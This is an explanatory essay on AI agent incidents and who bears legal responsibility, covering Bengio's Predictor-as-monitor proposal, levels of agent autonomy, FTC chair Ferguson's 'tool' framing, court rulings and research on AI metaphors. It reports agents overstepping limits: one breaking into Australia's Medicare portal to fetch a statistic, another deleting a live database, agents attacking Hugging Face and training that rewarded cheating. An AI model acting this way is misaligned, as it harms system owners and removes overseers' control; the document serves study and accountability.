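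Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 if a factory leaves a valve closed and 1 in 100 if it opens the valve. Opening the valve multiplies the odds by about ten. If the developer has set the limit at three, the system will not open the valve.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

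R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data, before training favors any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

Those numbers are illustrative, because the proof doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a disaster would take many false assurances that all fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible but still need to be tested on a trained system. The labeling step also has a list of requirements but no finished method, and a Predictor trained on badly labeled text might still learn to imitate people.

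The proof covers only aims that might arise inside the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, instructions that an attacker hides in a document, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2025 that anyone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking the system how to achieve a goal, following its advice and reporting what happened. They wanted laws and security measures to prevent this, since the design can't.

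In September 2026, LawZero received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, partly to pay for computers. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes Scientist AI mainly as a monitor for agents, or an "AI babysitter". Monitoring agents is less ambitious than replacing them, but it might be useful sooner. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. It also calls for independent checks and operational controls, because a forecast can only prevent harm if something acts on it.

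That month, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in the recent incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". A good Predictor would probably have recognized that breaking into Hugging Face was harmful, since some of the agents did so in their own reasoning. But it could have helped only if OpenAI had switched it on, which it had not done with its existing monitors, and had let it block commands.

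Bengio does not expect a safer design to be enough by itself. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) reports that he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argued that developers could build AI agents but should not give them complete control. They sorted AI systems into five levels by who controls how the program runs, then considered how each level affected values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people increase as users give up more control.

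More autonomous systems can also do more kinds of work, and accurate ones can save people more time. But Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that required full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code beyond limits set in advance. They illustrate the risk of giving up human control with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

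They also consider the view that fully autonomous AI could make up for human error and help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, but reply that even AI as capable as people should remain under some human control. This seems right, if incomplete, because a system could design a better crop without having the power to plant it across a continent.

### One invoice at five levels

The levels are easier to compare on a single task. Suppose an online shop receives an invoice for $4,800 from the company that supplies its boxes. At each level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the software takes over more of the work:

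| Level | What the software does | What people still decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Displays the supplier, amount and due date | The owner decides whether to pay, and makes the payment | It misreads the amount and the owner doesn't check |
| Router | Marks the invoice "routine" or "query" | The developer decides what happens to each kind | It marks a forged invoice "routine" |
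| Tool call | Chooses the payment function and fills in the account and amount | The developer decides what the function can do and when the program stops | It pays a thief who emailed "new bank details" |
| Multi-step agent | Checks the order, emails the supplier, pays, and judges when it has finished | The owner sets the task and the developer decides which functions exist | The bank is slow to confirm, so it pays twice |
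| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code if the existing functions can't finish the job | The owner sets the task | A payment limit stops it, so it writes a program that splits the payment into smaller ones |

The person goes from making the payment to only asking for it. The first level still has risks, since people pay forged invoices too. But there the owner can stop before pressing the button, whereas a customer of the fifth kind of agent may learn about the split payments from a bank statement.

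The scale measures who controls the program, which is a poor guide to how much money is at risk. A router sits near the bottom of the scale, but it can send thousands of dollars to a thief if the developer has arranged for every "routine" invoice to be paid at once. A fully autonomous agent can't pay anyone if it works on copies of old invoices, on a computer with no connection to the bank. Mitchell and colleagues recognize that access matters. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and say that technology companies had therefore held back agents that could make purchases on their own.

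A law against full autonomy would also need a more precise definition. The top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table covers any system that creates and runs new code, which would include ordinary coding agents such as those that rewrote Bun. Their text adds that the code must go beyond limits set in advance. That condition would exempt agents that stay within their limits, but a regulator would have to know whether the limits worked, and OpenAI itself misjudged this before the attack on Hugging Face.

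The owner also has limited time for approvals. If the shop receives 200 invoices a day and each takes three minutes to check, that is ten hours of work, and the owner will probably start approving them unread. It would be better to let the software pay small, regular bills to known suppliers and have it ask the owner about every new supplier and every change of bank details. The owner would then have fewer decisions to make and time to think about them.

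Two companies could use the same model to build very different products for the shop. One lets the model read invoices and prepare payments, but the bank pays only suppliers on a list the owner controls, and the owner must first confirm any unusual payment. The other gives the model the owner's bank password and email account and tells it to keep the suppliers happy, so the model can empty the account before the owner has read any invoices. The first product is much closer to Karnofsky's route planner, although its safety still depends on whether the model can get around the bank's checks.

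## Who answers for harm if AI is called a tool

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces American consumer protection law, compares AI to a hammer in order to hold AI companies responsible. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, an interviewer asked him what he could do about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct* reports that he promised to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools" for as long as he was chairman, and objected to describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". Townhall (2026), a conservative news site that shares his view, quotes the end of his answer: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

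Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was a tool to assure them that people controlled it. Ferguson accepts the description and adds that people who control a thing have nobody else to blame for what it does. A company that has spent years calling its product a tool can't easily object. Ferguson also claims that the agents did what people told them to do. Even if that claim is wrong, the principle that whoever uses a tool should be liable for the harm it causes could still be right.

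### The break-in at Medicare

The website was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the usual safeguards of its public products. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble getting the figures, so it broke into the portal and read non-public files.

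In November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the sequence from them, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal |
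| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in while reviewing old test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in |
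| October 6 | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

The direct harm was small. The portal holds totals rather than personal records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Ministers were angrier about the delay. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

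In Sydney, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not sent its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company had by then told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes Kwon as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, even when it had incomplete information.

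### What people told the agents to do

Ferguson said AI companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but that in "a lot of these circumstances" audit trails later showed otherwise. An audit trail is a record of the instructions a system received and the actions it took. He compared the incidents to an online joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified to learn that it has.

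Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of OpenAI's models, gave a model a fictional website to attack. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI explains that the fictional name happened to match a real web address, and that a setup error had connected the test to the internet. The model attacked the real site. The people who told it to attack a website of that name had also made the mistakes with the name and the connection.

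The Medicare case is different because OpenAI asked for a statistic. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on September 28, concedes that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". This is compatible with Ferguson's claim, since a company can order something it has no right to order. But Kwon said in his opening statement in Sydney that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which cites the Guardian. If Kwon is right, OpenAI gave the agent its aim and the agent chose the harmful step itself.

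The same distinction applies to people. A law firm that sends a courier to collect a parcel has told him to collect it. If he finds the depot locked and breaks a window, it would be odd for the firm to say that he had simply followed instructions, and just as odd for it to say that he had nothing to do with the firm. The published accounts of four incidents show why one has to ask about the aim and the step separately:

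| Incident | What people asked for | What the agent did | Known instruction to take the harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test | Attack a fictional website | Attacked a real one with the same name | Yes, though they meant another target |
| Medicare | Find a figure for spending on medicines | Broke into a government portal | None |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Took unsanctioned actions on the live internet | None, though no rule against involving outsiders either |
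| PocketOS | Do a routine task in a test copy of the system | Deleted the live database | None |

In its report on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI likewise called it an example of dangerous actions "that no human directed". People set the aim in all these cases, so Ferguson is right about that, but he is right about the harmful step only in Irregular's test.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that would be in worse trouble if they had ordered the break-ins, which is an obvious weakness. OpenAI has not published the complete records, and its own reading of them seems to have changed. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but Anews reports that the company later listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. Ferguson may have seen records that outsiders have not, and he said "a lot", not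 "all". But his claim about audit trails is hard to assess because he doesn't identify the audits.

The FTC may be able to settle the matter. The privacy lawyer Cobun Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, an October 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, that the agency's formal investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. He thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a standard that companies must meet in practice, by keeping tamper-proof logs of who authorized each task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. A remark on a stage is weak evidence for such a standard, but a company that expects the FTC to investigate it would be wise to keep these logs.

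Sometimes the developer has no log to examine. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used its models to make such contact, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy. Customers value such policies because they protect confidential work, but under them only the customer may be able to show what it asked the agent to do.

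### The quarrel over "rogue"

Several writers share Ferguson's suspicion that companies call an agent "rogue" to avoid blame. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that the word implies the agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He sees no sign that OpenAI had prohibited its agents from hacking. He thinks the company could have told them to find the information without entering private servers, and that its failure to do so suggests it wanted to see what they would do.

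Higgins bases his claim that a prohibition was missing largely on a post in which Altman described a review of the agents' "use of internet access". The post doesn't mention the agents' instructions, so it is weak evidence for a motive. He also quotes a New York Times report that the agents resorted to hacking after they struggled with mundane data collection. Most people would be unpleasantly surprised if an assistant sent to look up a number broke into an office to get it, whether or not anyone had forbidden burglary. But Higgins is right that this is a reason to examine the controls. However the agent is described, OpenAI had built the test, connected it to the internet and reduced the safeguards.

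Bernard Montel, a technology executive at Tenable, which sells security products, makes a similar complaint in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026). He describes AI models as "purely mathematical optimization engines" without malice or free will. An agent that behaves unpredictably, he says, is almost always doing what its makers optimized it to do, though perhaps by "a shortcut that the developers failed to anticipate." In saying so, he concedes much of what people mean by "rogue". Montel also tells businesses never to assume that a model will obey an instruction to stay off outside networks, and to block its access instead. This advice is sensible, but it would be unnecessary for a tool that only did what its user said, and it makes Higgins's remedy look inadequate.

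The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) defines "rogue" in a way that avoids much of this dispute. Under its definition, an agent can be rogue without malicious intent if it pursues its assigned goal by unauthorized methods. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was therefore rogue in this sense, and OpenAI can still be entirely responsible for it.

Australian politicians also saw no conflict between the two. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like", and Marles said it had chosen to "scale the fence". Ferguson would presumably dislike both phrases, but neither man blamed the software. Albanese complained to Altman, and the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. The law has long treated animals similarly. In many places a farmer pays for the crops his cattle trample, even if the cattle found the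 gap in the fence by themselves.

Denying that agents do unforeseen things also creates a practical problem, because it suggests that better orders are enough to prevent harm. OpenAI's investigators traced the Hugging Face attack partly to training that had reinforced attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the agents' tools. Better orders alone may not correct a habit acquired in training. Engineers have to find out which rewards produced it, change them and test whether the habit has gone. A regulator who looks only at the agent's instructions would never ask for that work, even though the company is also responsible for the training.

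### Three candidates for the wielder

Even with a hammer, the user doesn't always pay for the harm it causes. If the head flies off because the factory fitted it badly, the injured person can usually sue the manufacturer. If a roofer drops a hammer on a passerby while at work, his employer normally has to pay.

At least three parties can be called the wielder of an AI agent. The user gives the agent its task, the deployer builds the model into a product or service, and the developer trains the model. In the Medicare case OpenAI was all three, so Ferguson's principle is easy to apply. Three companies held these roles when the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in April 2026. PocketOS was the user, Cursor had built the coding program, and Anthropic had trained the model.

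PocketOS gave the agent its task and had left a powerful access token within its reach. Montel would assign much of the loss to PocketOS, because he holds that a business which gives an agent full access to a live database is liable for the damage. He would call PocketOS the deployer, since it put the agent to work on its own systems, though people disagree on the names of the roles. But PocketOS had asked for work on a test copy, and according to Markus Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent found the token in an unrelated file. Leaving the token there may have been careless, but that is different from giving the agent the token to use.

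Cursor made the harness, so it could have required a person to confirm any deletion of stored data. Cursor could argue that programmers buy agents to avoid constant interruptions, and that customers who want more checks can ask for them. The strength of that argument depends on what the product's settings allowed and what Cursor had told its customers about them.

Anthropic trained a model that guessed when it should have checked, according to the agent's own unreliable account. Under Montel's scheme, the developer pays if it promised specific limits and a defect made the model exceed them. Developers rarely promise that a model will never make a mistake, so an injured customer would have to show that this kind of guess was a defect and not one of the ordinary mistakes everyone has been warned about. That is hard to show when the system usually does the same job properly.

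A fourth company, the cloud provider Railway, could have prevented the loss as easily as anyone, though nobody would say it was using the agent.

American courts have an older way of judging such precautions, which the judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose one agent run in 10,000 wrongly deletes something, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per run. If a confirmation check before each deletion costs 20 cents of somebody's time per run and prevents nine in ten of these accidents, it saves $4.50 for 20 cents, so somebody should have added it. A deployer or cloud provider can add the check once for all its customers, while each customer would have to discover the danger separately. If the user always pays because the user "wielded" the agent, the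 companies best placed to add the check have less reason to do so.

A court would have to look at the contracts as well as the formula. Software companies commonly use their terms of service to limit what they owe a customer, so a small company that accepted such terms may bear a loss that somebody else could have prevented more cheaply.

### Courts and legislators on software that acts

American contract law treated software as a tool long before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The act's official comment says that when a person uses such a program, it "is a tool of that person", and that the user is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will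 of its own. If an online shop lets a program order its boxes and the program orders 4,000 instead of 400, the shop will usually struggle to escape the contract by arguing that no employee approved the order.

The comment also says that an electronic agent, once someone has started it, can act without that person's further attention. It says that programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and suggests that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The comment evidently accepts that a tool can act unattended. But the act is about whether electronic deals are valid, so it doesn't decide who pays when an agent breaks into a computer or deletes a database.

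A Canadian tribunal dealt with the opposite description, of AI as an agent responsible for itself, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's actual rule, stated on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one page against another.

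Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The small-claims tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear instance of what Ferguson wants, because the tribunal held the company responsible for the chatbot it had offered to the public. The tribunal didn't need to ask who had built the chatbot or whether anyone had instructed it to give the wrong answer.

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, calling the software a tool would have helped its maker. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, so the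 agent here was Workday, not its program. The ruling rested on the allegations that employers had handed over part of the work of rejecting applicants, and that the software took part in the decision instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

On that reasoning, the maker of an ordinary spreadsheet would not be liable, because a spreadsheet sorts applicants only as the employer tells it to. The more Workday's software worked like a simple tool, the stronger the company's defense would be. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over as well. Neither ruling decided whether discrimination had occurred.

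California's legislature has gone further than these decisions with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers all three candidates for the wielder. It bars them from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, whether or not the system acted autonomously.

AB 316 leaves other defenses in place. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. In a case like the one at PocketOS, each company could still blame the others. The argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm will get weaker with time. Before the summer of 2026, a developer might plausibly have said that no one expected a research agent to break into a government website, but the Medicare incident makes that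 harder to argue now.

### Hacking law needs a person who meant it

Criminal law is harder to apply to an agent's break-in, because it usually depends on what somebody intended. Lawyers at Alston & Bird note that a person who knowingly exploited a security flaw to enter another organization's computers would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that hacking laws are badly suited to making those creators liable. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the act requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer.

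If the Medicare portal had belonged to an American agency, prosecutors would have to find a person who meant to enter it. OpenAI's staff wanted a figure about skin medicines, and by their account they learned of the break-in weeks later. The agent chose the method, but if it is a tool, it has no intentions that a court could recognize. Calling it a tool may therefore leave prosecutors without anyone who had the required state of mind. They would have a better case against a company that kept running such agents after learning that they broke into systems, because they could argue that the company knew what would happen.

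Australia faced the same question. Its law also forbids computer intrusions, but according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the taskforce had to consider both whether anyone had broken the law and whether it was still adequate. The government was also considering compulsory reporting of security incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By December, the government planned to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

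Consumer law has an advantage here because the FTC generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant any harm. It can act against a practice that misleads consumers, or one that causes them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company that sold an unsafe agent as a safe one could be liable even if everyone who worked there meant well. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC can also hold AI companies to promises they made at the White House in September 2026, even though the accord they signed was voluntary.

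Ferguson thought the FTC might offer another route, because it can already act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches and this power might extend to AI developers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the break-in to report it. People caused that delay, so judging it doesn't require deciding what an agent is. The FTC would find it harder to act on the break-in itself, which involved aggregate statistics from a foreign health agency and would be difficult to count as a substantial injury to American consumers.

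In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed using these powers against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He dissented when the FTC penalized the company, arguing that the agency had not shown the injury the law requires. He also argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority and could discourage innovation. After he became chairman, the FTC withdrew the order.

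The two positions are consistent if AI is like a hammer, whose user answers for the harm done with it. Rytr made the tool and its customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI both made its agent and set it to work. The principle sounds severe toward OpenAI, but it would protect many developers, because customers give most commercial agents their tasks.

Calling AI a tool doesn't make clear who is responsible when an agent takes a harmful step on a harmless errand. If a health researcher asked a commercial agent for the same figures on skin medicines and it broke into the same portal, she could truthfully say she had only asked for a statistic. The developer could say it had never heard of her or the portal. In California, neither could blame the AI, and a court would have to decide between them based on what each knew about such agents and could have done to stop this one.

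## What the comparisons do to people who hear them

When Andrew Ferguson objects to "anthropomorphising", he assumes that the words people use for an AI agent affect whom they blame when it does damage. Anyone who calls AI a hammer to calm an audience also assumes the word will have an effect. Researchers have partly tested these assumptions by asking people for their own comparisons and by describing the same system differently to different groups.

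### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through the survey site Prolific, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After discarding unusable answers, including some that a chatbot seemed to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 types. These were the commonest:

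| What people compared AI to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator, engine, hammer or Swiss Army knife | 10% |
| A brain | 10% |
| A search engine | 9% |
| An assistant or employee | 8% |
| A robot | 8% |
| A computer or software | 7% |
| A library or encyclopedia | 5% |
| A force that will shape the future | 5% |

"Tool" was the most common comparison by a small margin, but nine in ten people chose something else. The category is also broad and includes hammers, calculators and car engines. People who chose a calculator may have been thinking of correct answers, while those who chose an engine may have been thinking of power. Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, compared AI to a thief.

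None of the 20 types is electricity or the printing press. The closest is AI as a force that will shape the future, which includes one participant's comparison of AI's arrival to the time "when smartphones took over". The survey can't show that historical comparisons are unpopular, because its question was about the best metaphor for how AI works, which lends itself to answers like a brain or a search engine rather than an event in history.

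Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34 percent, and a score for warmth, meaning friendliness and good intentions, rose by 41 percent. The score for competence fell by 8 percent. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share who called it a tool showed no statistically significant trend.

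The survey began the month Sam Altman told senators that GPT-4 was a tool. Over the following months, Americans moved towards the kind of description he had warned against. His wording may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many participants had heard it or what they would have said otherwise. The survey ended before AI agents were in wide use, so most participants were probably thinking of a program that answers questions.

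People who chose warm and competent metaphors trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Those who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, ethnicity and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness explained 6 percent more. These are correlations, and trust could easily be influencing the choice of metaphor, because someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to compare it to a wise friend.

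Cheng and colleagues worry that people who think of AI as a friend will rely on it too much, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". This is a good argument for "tool", since a person who thinks of a chatbot that way may be quicker to check its medical advice than one who thinks of it as a friend. But the survey only collected people's own metaphors, so it doesn't show whether hearing someone else say "tool" would make them more careful.

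### Who gets the credit and who pays the fine

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A Paris art collective called Obvious had selected the image, printed it and put it up for sale, apparently after making light changes to code that the 19-year-old artist Robbie Barrat had published online. Christie's had nevertheless advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". Barrat received none of the money, which all went to Obvious.

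In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues used a story based on this sale to find out how people divide responsibility. In their first study, those who saw the AI as more humanlike than most participants did gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among the rest. This could simply mean that some people are more inclined than others to see minds in machines.

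The second study tested the effect of the description itself. One group read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and another read about an AI artist that acted for itself. Judging by the published statistics, about 320 people took part, all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some read that the resulting picture had sold at a prestigious auction, and others that it had violated copyright law and led to a fine. All the participants then rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 of prize money or fines among the people involved.

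Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less, than those who read the "tool" version. They divided the money in the same pattern. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the artist's responsibility differed by a little under 0.4 standard deviations, so a typical reader of the "tool" version held the artist more responsible than about 65 percent of the other group did. The difference is real but modest, and both groups still held the artist most responsible.

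This result complicates Ferguson's argument. When the story made the AI an actor, people did hold it partly responsible, but they also assigned more of the blame to its builder and less to its user. The word "tool" may therefore protect a company that sells agents to customers, as may Ferguson's own principle.

The same effect could matter in a hospital. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research on the blog Making Science Public, summarizes an argument by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch about software that reads medical scans. They say that calling the software an "assistant" or a "friend" makes it easier to shift responsibility away from the doctor, while calling it a "tool" keeps the doctor responsible. Holding the doctor responsible seems fair if the doctor ignored an obvious mistake, but less fair if the software missed a tumor because of a fault in its training that no doctor could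 have detected.

Experiments with cars have found related effects. Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. In another study, by Gill, participants thought harming a pedestrian was more permissible for a self-driving car than for a human driver, because they placed more of the responsibility on the car.

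The art experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "tool" because the two stories also described different behavior. In one, a person operated the AI, and in the other, it acted independently. Readers who blamed the artist less may have been responding reasonably to a story in which the artist did less. Without a neutral version, we also can't tell whether "tool" reduced the blame placed on the technologist or "agent" increased it. People may also divide the blame for a copyright fine quite differently from the blame for a break-in at a government website.

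Epstein and colleagues chose two extremes, but many descriptions of AI lie between them. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a discussion of AI art, considers AI as a collaborator and argues that the human remains the main source of intention and accountability even when the system is partly autonomous. That claim is about how creative work is organized, and an audience that heard the word "collaborator" might still assign half the blame to the machine.

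### A chatbot introduced as a toddler

A comparison can also raise or lower people's expectations of a system, and they may then judge the system against those expectations. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a chatbot that helped people plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. The chatbot was actually one of five customer-support workers typing replies. The workers didn't know how the researchers had introduced the system, so they couldn't adjust their behavior to match.

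The main experiment had 140 participants after the researchers excluded 13 who suspected that they were talking to a person. Some read that the bot was modeled after a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Others read that it was modeled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a fifth group read no metaphor at all. Everyone rated the bot on scales from 1 to 5:

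| Average rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The less impressive introductions lowered people's expectations but improved their final opinion. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since people were pleasantly surprised when a bot described as a toddler could book a flight, and less forgiving when one described as a professional made them wait. A second study found that people's intention to use the bot fell quickly as the metaphor suggested more competence. In a third, people who had not yet tried the system were more attracted to the versions described as competent and warm. A company that describes its product in grand terms may therefore attract customers but lose them once they have used it.

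All four metaphors compared the bot to a kind of person, so the experiment doesn't show how users would react to a bot introduced as a tool. It was also small, with about 28 people for each introduction, and the task was harmless, so participants had no reason to ask whether the bot might do something they hadn't requested.

A comparison may have less influence once people can check it for themselves. Someone who hears that a chatbot is like a calculator can ask it a few questions and find out how often it is wrong. The claim that AI will become safe as electricity did is about the coming decades, so a listener can't test it by using a chatbot. If experience is what corrects misleading comparisons, the historical ones will probably last longer than comparisons to tools.

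Neither Khadpe's participants nor Epstein's read about electricity or the printing press, and neither experiment measured fear of AI or support for regulation. To test whether comparing AI to electricity reassures people, researchers could give one group a short article about AI, a second group the same article with a paragraph making the comparison, and a third group a version in which that paragraph also mentions wiring codes and inspectors. They could then ask all three groups how dangerous they think AI is and whether they support regulating it, and ask again a month later. The third group is needed because the longer paragraph might increase support for regulation while the shorter one reduces it.

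### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change what people want from their government comes from experiments about crime, published in 2011. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Both versions of the report had the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. They then asked what the city should do.

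Roughly three quarters of the people who read a description of crime as a beast proposed tougher enforcement, such as hiring more police. A little over half of those who read about crime as a virus did the same, and they were more likely to propose dealing with causes such as poverty. When asked what had influenced them, almost everyone pointed to the statistics.

This research has encouraged strong claims. In *Narrative Frames*, a paper on how to analyze metaphors in debates about AI, Stone (2026) calls well-chosen metaphors "highly persuasive", citing later work by the same psychologists among other studies. He thinks they have most influence when a subject is complicated and the audience is anxious and unfamiliar with it, which is true of many discussions of AI.

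Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the crime result. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers repeated the test and improved it by adding a version of the report without a metaphor and by asking for people's opinions before the reading as well as after it. Across four experiments they found no effect of the metaphor. Reading the report moved people towards enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that public opinion about crime had changed in the meantime and that the list of possible answers needed adjusting. They also reported new experiments in which the metaphor had an effect again.

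It seems that one word can sometimes change some people's answers, by an amount that depends on the wording and on what they thought beforehand. A large, dependable effect should have appeared again in a careful repetition. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that "tool" or "the new electricity" has a bigger effect on opinions about AI. Stone may be right that people are easier to sway on unfamiliar subjects, but that would also make it easier for the next speaker to change their minds back.

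### From a survey answer to a law

Even a reliable effect in a survey can fail to influence the law. Suppose 60 percent of voters favor licensing the most capable AI models, and that hearing AI compared to electricity lowers this to 54 percent among people questioned a minute later. If half of all voters hear the comparison and half of the effect lasts until the next election, support falls to 58.5 percent. Most voters still favor licensing, and its supporters have had time to respond with a comparison of their own, such as to nuclear weapons.

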